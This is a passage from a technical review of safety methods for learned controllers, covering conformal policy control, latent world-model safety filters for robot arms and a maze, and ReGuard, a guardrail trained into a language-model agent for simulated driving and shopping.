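A very small β reproduces the trusted policy, and a very large one reproduces the new policy. Suppose a car can wait, pass behind a pedestrian or pass in front, and these actions force the pedestrian to stop in 1, 5 and 60 percent of cases. The limit then has this effect:

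| Policy | Wait | Pass behind | Pass in front | Pedestrian has to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Limited, β = 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 4.2% |
| Limited, β = 5 | 36% | 55% | 9% | 8.5% |
| New | 20% | 30% | 50% | 31.7% |

The designer does not know the last column and has to estimate it from actions taken by the trusted policy:

1. Start with a small β and weight each recorded action by its probability under the limited policy divided by its probability under the trusted one.
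2. Compute the weighted failure rate, adding one imaginary failure with the largest possible weight.
3. If the result is at most α, increase β and repeat. Otherwise, use the last β that passed.

With 1,000 recorded actions in their expected proportions, β = 5 gives an adjusted failure rate of 9.4 percent and passes at α = 0.1. With 100 actions, the imaginary failure has more weight, so the rate rises to 16 percent and the search stops at a smaller β.

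The search starts from the safe end because the failure rate may rise and fall as β grows. A designer who tested every β and kept the least conservative one that looked safe would tend to pick a value that happened to look safer in the data than it is, which is the optimizer's curse again.

To act, the agent draws a proposal from the new policy and accepts it with probability min{1, β·π₀(a)/π(a)}. If it rejects the proposal, it draws another. At β = 5, the car accepts one in ten proposals to pass in front and all other proposals. Changing the tolerance requires a new β but no retraining.

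The theorem bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced by another. For α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 11.8 percent. It is marginal, and it assumes that the trusted policy really does meet the tolerance and that both policies give some probability to the same actions. The situations the agent meets must also keep the same distribution. A pedestrian's immediate reaction to a maneuver causes no problem, because the recorded loss includes it. But if people learn over several months that the car usually yields and begin to step out more often, the old data no longer apply.

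The exact weights also require a sum over all possible orderings of the data. Prinster and colleagues approximate that sum and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the theorem does not fully cover the procedure they ran.

Three of their four experiments test the control of a policy:

- In active learning, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending. Each run began with 48 records and added ten. The method kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20 percent target while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unrestricted model.
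- In sequence design, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed strings of 32 symbols for an artificial problem modeled on protein engineering. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon became infeasible. Tolerances above 60 percent gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.
- In a two-dimensional optimization problem with a tolerance of 40 percent, violations stayed well below the limit. A standard method exceeded it at all three settings tested, with similar or slightly lower rewards.

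The fourth experiment tests an extension of the underlying calibration theory on a language model's medical answers. A filter removes doubtful claims to limit the share of remaining claims that are false. This share can rise as the filter becomes stricter. If one of ten claims is false and the filter removes five true ones, the share doubles from 10 to 20 percent. Older conformal methods assume that a stricter setting never increases the loss, which here is the false share. The extended method kept this share at or below every target from 0.5 to 10 percent and retained at least as many true claims as the two alternatives.

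These results are good evidence that the method can control a failure rate while a policy changes. They are weaker evidence about safety when people are involved, because the constraints in all three policy experiments were artificial, a failure did little more than waste a trial, and a tolerance of 60 percent would be useless for a car.

### When one failure is irreversible

Adaptive conformal inference and Conformal Decision Theory cannot be the only protection against an irreversible failure, because they correct the robot after losses have occurred and their bounds permit an early failure if enough safe steps follow. They are more useful when the loss measures near misses. Lekeufack and colleagues' robot responds to its distance from people, so it can become more cautious before it hits anyone.

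Weighted calibration, robust regions, interaction-aware calibration and Conformal Policy Control all limit the risk before the new policy acts. They are suitable in principle, but their error level applies to each deployment separately. At an error level of 1 percent per trip, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent trips is 63 percent. Keeping that chance to 1 percent requires an error level of about 0.01 percent per trip. With a largest weight of 9, as in the example at β = 5, Conformal Policy Control needs about 90,000 trusted actions without failure to reach that level.

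The limit on the policy also gives some protection that does not depend on those data. At β = 5 in the example, no action is more than about nine times as common as under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy causes one fatal accident per billion encounters, the limited policy causes at most about nine per billion, provided that people respond to each action as before. A planner that always drives its single best route has no action probabilities to limit. It can use interaction-aware calibration, but its safety then depends on an upper limit for human reactions that nobody has measured reliably.

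## A robot arm playing Jenga with a learned world model

The methods so far describe a system by coordinates that a sensor can measure, such as a car's position and speed, but some failures have no convenient coordinates. If a robot arm lifts an open bag of candy by its closed end, the candy falls out. Nobody has equations of motion for the bag or a formula for the distance to a spill, but a camera image clearly shows whether there is candy on the table. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore computed the safety value in the latent space of a world model trained on images. They call the result a latent safety filter.

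Their filter relies on the world model even in situations that the training data do not cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds a calibrated check for such situations. The researchers tested their method, UNISafe, on a robot arm that pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower without letting it collapse.

### A safety value computed from images

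An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent z, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on labeled images gives each latent a margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe images and negative for failures. The labels mark only visible failures, so the classifier can recognize a spill but not the sharp pull that makes a spill unavoidable.

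Detecting the sharp pull takes a safety value that looks ahead. Reinforcement learning trains this value and a fallback policy without moving the robot. The algorithm encodes a recorded image and then chains the dynamics model's predictions, a process that researchers call imagination. It updates the value with the discounted safety recursion

V(z) = (1−γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

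where z′ is the predicted next latent and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the model predicts several possible outcomes, the recursion averages V(z′) over them.

Setting γ = 1 gives the recursion from the braking example, with ℓ(z) as the distance to failure. That recursion has more than one solution, because any constant below every ℓ(z) also satisfies it. With γ below 1, each update shrinks the difference between any two candidate value functions to at most γ times its previous size, so there is only one solution.

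The discount also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose ℓ is 1 in safe states and −1 in failure, and the robot will fail in n steps whatever it does. The recursion then gives V = 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.85, V is below zero four steps before the failure but +0.11 five steps before it, so the filter would treat a doomed state as safe. With γ = 0.9999, V stays below zero up to about 6,900 steps before the failure. Seo and colleagues start γ at 0.85 in their robot-arm tasks and raise it to 0.9999 during training.

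Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that drives at constant speed and can only steer. They could compare the results with an exact solution on a grid. The filter, which received images and the car's heading, classified states almost as accurately as one that received the true coordinates. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starts at which the exact solution could avoid it, compared with 246 for the policy with true coordinates.

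In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36 to 20 percent. In tests with a real arm and an open bag of Skittles, it reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, although each condition had only 15 runs. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) has since used the approach for obstacle avoidance on a real humanoid robot.

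### The imagined car jumps to safety

Seo and colleagues show how this kind of filter can fail. They trained a world model on images of a Dubins car that had to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the data never showed the car inside the rectangle. When a sequence of actions took the imagined car into the rectangle, the model next predicted that the car was outside it again, in a safe position.

Because the recursion takes the maximum over actions, it can use this jump as an escape route, and the filter then allows the real car to enter the rectangle. Missing data can also make the filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the training data, their filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

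In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in the recurrent type of world model that UNISafe uses. Predictions that began in unfamiliar states drifted toward regions with plenty of training data, even when the real system would have gone elsewhere. A model of directly measured joint positions and speeds became unstable instead, which makes the error easier to notice. They caution that this comparison is an observation from plots, not a definitive finding.

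### How UNISafe detects unfamiliar predictions

After the jump, the imagined car is in a familiar place, so checking the predicted latent alone reveals nothing unusual. UNISafe therefore checks the transition, meaning the latent before the jump together with the action.

It trains small networks to predict the next latent, ten for the car and five for the robot arm, each starting from different random weights. They learn from the same data as the world model, so their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. Each network predicts a normal distribution, whose width represents ordinary noise such as small variations in how a block slides.

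UNISafe has to separate disagreement from this noise, because more data would reduce the first but not the second. It computes

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution),

where H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term includes both noise and disagreement, and the second includes only noise.

For example, suppose two networks predict how far a block will slide. If both predict 2 cm with the same standard deviation, u is 0, however noisy the sliding is. If one predicts 2 cm and the other 3 cm, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.12. If both standard deviations are 0.25 cm instead, u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equally wide distributions.

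Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε on u from 30 held-out calibration trajectories. For Jenga, they scored each trajectory by the 90th percentile of its u values. With a tolerated error of 10 percent, the threshold is the 28th smallest of the 30 scores. They also considered scoring each trajectory by its largest u, but a few noisy values then pushed the threshold so high that many unfamiliar transitions passed.

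UNISafe then adds unfamiliar transitions to the failure set by replacing the margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the image shows a failure or if u exceeds the threshold. The safety value is trained on this margin with the same recursion as before. Because the recursion keeps the smallest margin along a trajectory, the imagined car's return to a safe place no longer cancels its trip through the rectangle. The fallback policy also learns to turn away several steps before the model's predictions become unreliable.

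At runtime, the filter replaces a proposed action with a fallback action if the proposed action's u exceeds ε or the safety value of the predicted next latent is too low. If the fallback action's u also exceeds ε, the robot stops and waits for a person. In a Jenga demonstration, the robot kept working when the target block had a different color, but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

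### Results with cars, blocks and a real tower

In one car test, the 1,000 training trajectories never entered the forbidden area, so UNISafe had to infer the danger from disagreement alone. It correctly classified 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it identified to 43 percent. (Seo and colleagues count "safe" as the positive result, so they report this as a true-negative rate falling from 0.95 to 0.43.) Lowering it by 0.3 raised the share to only 96 percent and increased the false-alarm rate from 7 to 15 percent.

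In a second car test, the data consisted of 1,000 careful trajectories and 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. The earlier filter classified 30 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 percent for UNISafe. With 500 random trajectories, the two filters were equally accurate. The uncertainty check therefore helped mainly when the data contained few failures.

The block-plucking test used a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starts, with these results in percent:

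| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, noise not separated | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The last version uses the variance of the networks' average predictions, which does not separate noise from disagreement. Its failure rate is 2 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance even with 1,000 runs, but its share of unfinished tasks is 20 points higher.

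The benefit also depends on the policy that proposes the actions. With a policy trained by imitating successful runs, the arm failed in 44 percent of runs without a filter, 51 percent with the earlier filter and 15 percent with UNISafe. A filter with an unreliable world model can therefore do worse than no filter. UNISafe left 28 percent of these tasks unfinished, compared with 4 percent without a filter.

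For the real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues trained on 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. The blocks always had nearly the same arrangement. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed in 8 percent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 percent with the earlier filter, even though they had set the earlier filter to intervene at a higher safety value.

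This is a large difference, but every replay came from a failed run, so the test could not measure how often UNISafe would block a good move. Replayed actions also do not adapt to an intervention the way a person's would. Seo and colleagues also had a person control the arm. UNISafe let the operator tilt and pull blocks and intervened when the movements became erratic, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for this trial.

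### A guarantee about familiar transitions

The conformal guarantee for Jenga covers new trajectories from the same distribution as the calibration data. With at least 90 percent probability, u is at or below the threshold for at least 90 percent of the transitions in such a trajectory. The robot takes 15 steps per second, so a ten-second run has 150 transitions, and up to 15 of them can exceed the threshold without violating the guarantee. The 90 percent probability is also marginal, meaning that it is an average over possible calibration sets. With 30 trajectories per set, about 15 percent of calibration sets give a threshold for which the true probability is below 85 percent.

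This guarantee limits how often UNISafe flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar, but not how often the filter misses a hazard. In the first car test, the threshold that was 0.3 too high satisfied the guarantee by a wider margin than the calibrated one, yet it raised the share of missed unsafe states from 5 to 57 percent. The calibrated threshold worked well because disagreement happened to separate safe from unsafe states in that test.

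No threshold set on familiar data alone can bound misses on unfamiliar data. Suppose two robots have identical calibration data, so the procedure gives both a threshold of 0.8. The filter catches every hazard the first robot meets, because those hazards have a u of 1.5, but misses every hazard the second meets, because those have a u of 0.3. Nobody can tell from the calibration data which kind of hazard a robot will meet, so a bound on misses would have to hold for both robots, and the only such bound is 100 percent. More calibration trajectories would not help. The same argument applies to any threshold that accepts some transitions, since a hazard could have the same u as one of them.

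A useful bound on misses therefore needs either an assumption about the u values of hazards or a calibration set of labeled hazards. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) takes the second approach for a filter whose user specifies the failure with an image. It calibrates on pairs of images labeled as similar, which guarantees that the filter recognizes a chosen share of new similar pairs. The guarantee applies only to failures like the labeled ones. It also covers only the similarity measure, not the errors in the learned safety value to which the filter applies the resulting threshold.

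Seo and colleagues make the same distinction for UNISafe. Their component-level guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar transitions. They leave a system-level guarantee to future work. It would limit how often the tower falls, which also depends on the classifier, the world model, the safety value and the fallback policy.

One way to bound the failure rate of the whole system is to count its failures, as in the test of an ensemble of filters for an overtaking car. The Jenga tower collapsed in 4 of 50 replays (8 percent), which puts the failure rate below about 17 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided that future runs resemble the replays. That bound is about twice the observed rate, but it covers every part of the filter at once.

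### Hazards that cause no disagreement

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a hazard that its ensemble did not detect. They added a slippery zone in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions continued to agree, and u stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble evaluates a latent and an action before the outcome is known, so it cannot directly detect that the car has moved farther than predicted.

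Their alternative compares each predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the next image. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn recent errors into a radius, then finds the lowest safety value within that radius of the prediction. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away. Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on a real arm that threw a tomato into a trash can, delaying the camera images to make the predictions wrong. It rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best competing method.

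In one of Cao and Bansal's tests, which disturbed the world model of a simulated arm, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but the arm often stalled and left its task unfinished. Cao and Bansal's own method reacts only after a prediction error has appeared, and they state that it provides no formal safety guarantee. They also warn that filtering can break exchangeability if the calibration trajectories contain no recovery actions. This policy-induced shift can also affect UNISafe's threshold, because its calibration data were collected along with the training data, before the filter existed.

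Berger and colleagues found another reason why disagreement can miss errors. Disagreement reliably indicated uncertainty about a single step, but over long imagined trajectories it fell while the true error remained high, because the predictions had drifted back to familiar regions. UNISafe can catch an abrupt jump at the step where it happens, but a gradual drift could stay below the threshold at every step.

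UNISafe deliberately excludes ordinary noise from u, but noise can also cause failures. Suppose an action leads to a safety value of 1 in 80 percent of cases and −1 in the rest. The average is 0.6, so the filter passes an action that fails one time in five. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces this average with a worst case, as in the quadrotor's game against a disturbance. An opponent may change the predicted distribution of the next latent, but only within a calibrated distance and without making the result unfamiliar. In a test with a real arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the failure rate fell from 44 to 13 percent. In a simulated block task, removing the limit on unfamiliar latents made the filter so cautious that the arm never succeeded.

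A hazard may also be missing from the latent. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A latent filter that used only a color camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time. An ensemble trained on the color camera's latent would probably not have helped, since it would treat differences caused by the hidden temperature as noise. Kim and colleagues found that using infrared images during training made the filter safer, but also more cautious, even when the robot had only the color camera at runtime.

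## Visual navigation: how many safe actions a calibrated filter refuses

UNISafe's calibration limits how often its filter flags a familiar transition, but not how many hazards it misses. Calibrating on recorded hazards guarantees a bound on misses, but the filter also refuses some safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions such a filter refuses with three kinds of latent in a simulated maze.

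A planner with a learned world model steers a ball through a U-shaped maze, where a block sits in one of seven cells, chosen at random. Only the camera images show the block. Each action is five short pushes, and the ball brakes whenever the filter refuses an action. An action is a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterward.

### Calibrating on collisions

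The data came from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8 percent of the actions were hazards. Mootz and colleagues reserved 600 episodes for calibration and drew one hazard from each of the 598 that contained a suitable one. A classifier gives every action a danger score. The threshold is the hazard score at rank ⌊δ(n+1)⌋, which is the 11th smallest for δ = 0.02 and n = 598. An exchangeable new hazard scores below this threshold with probability 11/599, or 1.8 percent.

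For δ = 1 percent, the minimum is 99 recorded hazards, so a real ball would have to hit something 99 times. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrated warning systems for drivers and robot grippers on unsafe examples. It proves that with only n recorded hazards, fewer than the minimum, a broad class of rules that use only the rank of the new score have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n+1)δ. With 50 hazards and δ = 1 percent, such a rule raises an alarm in at least 49 percent of safe situations.

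Refusing an action protects the ball only if braking works. A state is recoverable if ten braking actions avoid every contact and leave the ball at rest. After the ball brakes once from such a state, the remaining nine actions still bring it to rest without contact, and a tenth keeps it there. The new state is therefore recoverable too. The ball can leave the recoverable set only if the planner proposes a hazardous action and the filter accepts it. So if the starting state is drawn from a distribution over recoverable states that satisfies the calibration assumption, the probability of leaving the set in one step is at most δ.

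The theorem holds for any score, however poor. If the score were a random number unrelated to the maze, the filter would accept about 2 percent of hazards, as guaranteed, but it would also accept only about 2 percent of safe actions.

### One latent, one decision

A better classifier cannot always fix this. If the encoder maps two states to the same latent, any filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action must make the same decision in both. If the action is safe in one state and hazardous in the other, the filter is wrong in one of them. A second encoder can recover information that the first one dropped, but only if the images contained it.

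Neural encoders rarely give two recorded images exactly the same latent, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is a small example:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 8 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and misses no hazard has to refuse B and D. It thereby refuses 30 + 10 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40 percent. In general, let cell j contain a(j) safe transitions and b(j) hazards. Missing no hazard means refusing every cell with b(j) ≥ 1, which refuses at least

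Σ a(j) over cells with b(j) ≥ 1, divided by Σ a(j) over all cells.

This is the overlap, and a filter that refuses exactly those cells attains it.

Requiring that no hazard be missed makes the overlap sensitive to rare hazards. Accepting cell B would reduce refusals to 10 percent but would miss two of the ten hazards. The overlap also depends on cell size, and falls to zero for any latent if every transition has its own cell. The overlap is useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it is not a lower bound for a trained classifier, which can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell.

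### Where to put the safety labels

The three designs use the safety labels in different places. The first uses them to train a classifier on top of a frozen world model. The second adds them to the world model's training loss, so that the planner and the filter share one latent. The third trains a separate encoder on safety labels alone and leaves the world model unchanged. Pretrained networks can also supply the encoder. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the trade-offs between freezing these networks, fine-tuning them and training from scratch.

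Mootz and colleagues used the same planner throughout and calibrated every filter at δ = 2 percent. The table gives percentages, with a filter that reads the true state for comparison:

| Filter | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes with a contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72 | 48 |
| True state | – | – | 26 | 74 | 3 |
| Frozen world model | 96–97 | 1.8 | 30 | 39 | 4 |
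| Labels in the world model's loss | 94–96 | 2.1 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46 | 2.1 | 16 | 72 | 7 |

The first three measures come from recorded random actions. The last two come from 150 episodes with the planner, and the goal measure covers only the 109 in which the block did not cut off the goal. At nearly the same miss rate, the separate encoder's filter refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Those two stopped the planner short of the goal in 61 and 68 percent of episodes, compared with 22 percent for the separate encoder. This partly explains their lower contact rates, since a stopped ball doesn't hit anything.

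To test whether each latent retained information about the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the frozen world model distinguished none of the pairs, the jointly trained one distinguished 10 percent, and the one with a separate encoder distinguished 86 percent. This is strong evidence that the world model had discarded information about the block, even though the block was visible in its input images.

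This does not show in the overall miss rate. The filter on the frozen model accepted 1.8 percent of all hazards but 15.3 percent of those caused by the block. With the separate encoder, the miss rate for block hazards was 2.9 percent. Most hazards involved walls, which a filter can anticipate from position and velocity. Calibrating on block hazards alone would correct the miss rate, but a filter that cannot locate the block would have to refuse many more safe actions.

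The comparison is less informative about why the separate encoder did better, because that encoder also had a different architecture, used a latent of 20 numbers instead of 192, and learned to predict braking time as well as hazards. The jointly trained model had only one training run, with one weight for the safety labels. The information in a classifier's input is not the only factor, since the classifier on the true state refused more safe actions than the one on the separate encoder's latent. The choice of latent matters most at strict error levels. At δ = 20 percent, all three filters refused about 4 percent of safe actions, while at δ = 0.2 percent they refused 67, 64 and 28 percent, in the order of the table.

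### When the camera does not show the hazard

Kim and colleagues studied a case in which no image encoder could have helped. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the filter had to prevent spills. One world model used only a camera, while another also used a touch sensor on the gripper. For both, the researchers recorded 50 spills and set the miss rate at 12 percent, so the threshold was the sixth-lowest predicted spill probability. The threshold was 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with touch added.

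With a full bottle, each filter allowed 7 of 50 pours, or 14 percent. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed 18 percent of the harmless pours and the one with touch allowed 60 percent. Calibration had made the two filters about equally safe, so the lack of touch data affected the camera-only filter almost entirely by making it refuse more harmless pours.

The camera images showed a spill once it had happened, so testing whether a latent identifies failures would not have revealed the problem. The labels have to describe the outcome of an action, as they do in the overlap. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, a vehicle on a hot plate looked burnt only after it had left the plate. The camera-only filter learned to stop the vehicle on the plate, where the damage stayed invisible. With an infrared camera, the filter learned to drive the vehicle away before it overheated.

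### Margins for a certificate on the latent

Another line of work asks when a proof about the latent also holds for the real system. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, count a latent as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. They then use a barrier function h, which is zero or more in the permitted region. According to the latent model, the controller ensures that h changes at a rate of at least −αh. If the true motion of the latent differs from the model by at most γ, and the slope of h is at most L, then in reality

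dh/dt ≥ −αh − Lγ.

At h = −Lγ/α the right side is zero, so h cannot fall further. The designer therefore has to leave a margin of Lγ/α. In one example, two vehicles must stay 4.5 units apart, and an unmodeled disturbance can push them together at a speed of 1. With α = 2 and L = 1, the margin is 0.5, which puts the barrier at a distance of 5. In simulation, the vehicles stayed the required distance apart even when the disturbance always pushed them together.

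The researchers chose that latent by hand. For a learned latent, γ has to bound the error at every relevant state, and testing cannot establish that it does. Lutkus and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to estimate the error in future work.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that γ can be zero while the system is heading for failure. Its encoder for a cart balancing a pole keeps the pole's motion but discards the cart's position, even though the cart must stay on a track. Two simulated runs produced identical latents while the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9. No monitor that reads only the latent and the control input could have distinguished the two runs.

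A certificate therefore needs a second margin, the fiber defect, which is the largest drop in true safety between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent. The defect stays finite if the hidden part of the state settles on its own, but can be infinite if that part drifts without limit. In tests with learned encoders, adding a loss term for the cart's position reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The estimated margins left a usable region for 29 of 30 encoders trained with the term and for none of 29 trained without it. The model error did not reflect this difference and was slightly larger, on average, for the better encoders.

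Adding safety information to the loss worked much better here than in the maze, but these encoders received the true state instead of images, and the safety term had ten times the weight. The maze result does not show that joint training fails in general. Computing the defect requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety, while computing the overlap requires only recorded outcomes.

### From one action to an episode

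The maze theorem covers one decision, while an episode has up to 60. If every proposal were a hazard, the 2 percent limits would add up to 120 percent, which guarantees nothing. If 16.8 percent of proposals were hazards, as in the random data, the limit would be 60 × 0.168 × 0.02, or about 20 percent per episode. The observed 7 percent is below that limit, but the true share of hazards among the planner's proposals is unknown. Limiting the risk to 1 percent per episode without knowing that share would require δ = 1/6,000 and at least 5,999 calibration hazards.

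*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sum. A person watches a robot and stops each run when it first becomes unsafe, and the calibration uses only these final states. If a run ends unsafely without any alarm, its final state had no alarm, and the probability of that is at most ε, however long the run.

The same idea would work in the maze if Mootz and colleagues calibrated on the first hazard of each unfiltered planner run and kept the ball braked after the first refusal. The chance of leaving the recoverable set at any point in the episode would then be at most δ. But the filter with the separate encoder braked at least once in 57 percent of the episodes with a reachable goal, so keeping the ball braked at that threshold would let at most 43 percent of them reach the goal, instead of 72 percent.

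If the planner resumes after braking, it continues from a state that it might never have reached without the filter. Feldman and colleagues observed the effect of such a shift in simulated quadrotor flights, where the original planner crashed in 52 percent of runs. Forbidding it to enter the region flagged as unsafe reduced crashes only to 32 percent, because the remaining crashes shifted to the corners of obstacles, outside that region. Leaving the planner unchanged until an alarm and then steering toward earlier safe flights reduced crashes to 14 percent.

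### When hazards are exchangeable

Exchangeability is most plausible when each calibration hazard comes from a separate episode and the same planner, environment and filter produce the new hazards. Luo and colleagues point out that a new driving situation can be exchangeable with situations from other drives even if successive situations on the same drive are related. The miss rate then holds for each situation, but misses may cluster. Clustering matters more to the operator of a large fleet than to a driver who meets one hazard.

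A calibrated filter can keep its miss rate near the target when the mix of hazards changes somewhat, as long as the calibration set contains every kind. Feldman and colleagues varied which side of a room their quadrotor started from, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. The miss rate stayed near its 5 percent target when the calibration data included starts from both sides, even in a ratio of one to three. When the data came from only one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights began on the other.

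The maze experiment meets the first condition but not the second. Its calibration hazards came from random actions whose push could change at each of the five steps, while the planner held one push for all five. The planner also chose its actions by optimization, which may favor actions the model overrates. Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the bound to actions the planner proposes.

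Calibrating on the planner's own hazards is feasible in a simulator, which can run a refused action to see whether it would have caused a collision. A real robot never observes the outcome of an action it refused, so data collected while the filter is active contain only the hazards the filter missed. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the filter's switching rule during operation, so its bound applies only to a long-run average.

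## A language model that drives and shops from text: ReGuard

In the maze and the Jenga tower, the agent saw images and could stop as a fallback. A language model agent reads and writes text, and its output may become a steering command or a click on a payment button. Most guardrails, the runtime checks on such agents, classify the text and block it if it looks unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) instead trained ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail") to predict where an action leads and replace it if it leads to failure. They tested it on simulated driving and online shopping. The conference version appeared in July 2026.

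### The safe set behind the text

An action here is a sequence of tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model writes one at a time. Ordinary software turns the finished sequence into a turn of the wheel or a click. The other terms carry over as follows:

| Control term | Driving | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and heading of the car | Items in the cart and removals left |
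| Observation | Text giving distances and angles | Text version of the web page |
| Action | A letter for left, straight or right | The number of a "Remove item" link |
| Distance to failure | Distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge | Budget minus cart total |

The distance to failure depends on the state of the world, not the wording, so a purchase that overdraws an account counts as a failure even if it is politely worded. The latent is the model's encoding of recent observations and actions. Pandya and colleagues treat each latent as representing a single state. They note that if several states fit the same text, the analysis has to protect against the worst of them.

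For example, suppose a cart holds eight items priced at $30, $25, $20, $15, $12, $10, $9 and $8, a total of $129, and the budget is $50. The agent can remove a limited number of items before the store checks out. The cart starts over budget, so only the total at checkout can count as a failure. With three removals left, the agent can lower the total to $54 at best, by removing the three most expensive items. The safety value is therefore −$4, and failure is certain. With four removals left, the lowest possible total is $39, and the safety value is $11.

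Suppose the agent has four removals and uses the first on the $8 item. This is a poor choice, but a safety filter allows it because removing the three most expensive items afterward would still bring the total down to $46. If the agent then proposes to remove the $15 item, the lowest total it can still reach is $51, so the filter rejects the proposal and removes the $30 item instead. A guardrail that checks only one step ahead could not distinguish these two removals, because the cart is over budget after either one.

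ReGuard has to learn this value from the text of the page, but a short program could compute it by sorting the prices. The task therefore provides a correct answer to check ReGuard against, but it does not show how well the method works where nobody can compute one.

### Training token scores as safety values

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which it normally converts into a probability. ReGuard treats the score as the safety value of writing that token. If even the highest score is negative, the model predicts failure whichever token it writes.

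Pandya and colleagues started from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters released in September 2024. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using nearly the same discounted recursion as the image-based filters. The simulator provides the distance to failure, replacing the image classifier, so nobody has to label text as safe or unsafe. For driving, they extended the recursion so that the value is positive only if the car can also reach its goal.

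Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and a model that optimizes only for safety may start writing gibberish. To avoid this, Pandya and colleagues restricted each choice to the smallest set of tokens that together had 90 percent of the probability under the original model. The usual remedy, penalizing the model for moving away from its original scores, would shift the safety values and could change their sign, which the filter needs to tell safe from unsafe.

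The world changes only when the message is complete, so the final token gets the new distance to failure and earlier tokens keep the distance from the previous state. The discount factor is 0.99 for the final token and 1 for the others, so the length of a message does not affect how much the future is discounted.

Training took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping, each on a single graphics card. A filter for the same driving task that read the car's true position and heading took one hour to train.

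### Steering around two obstacles

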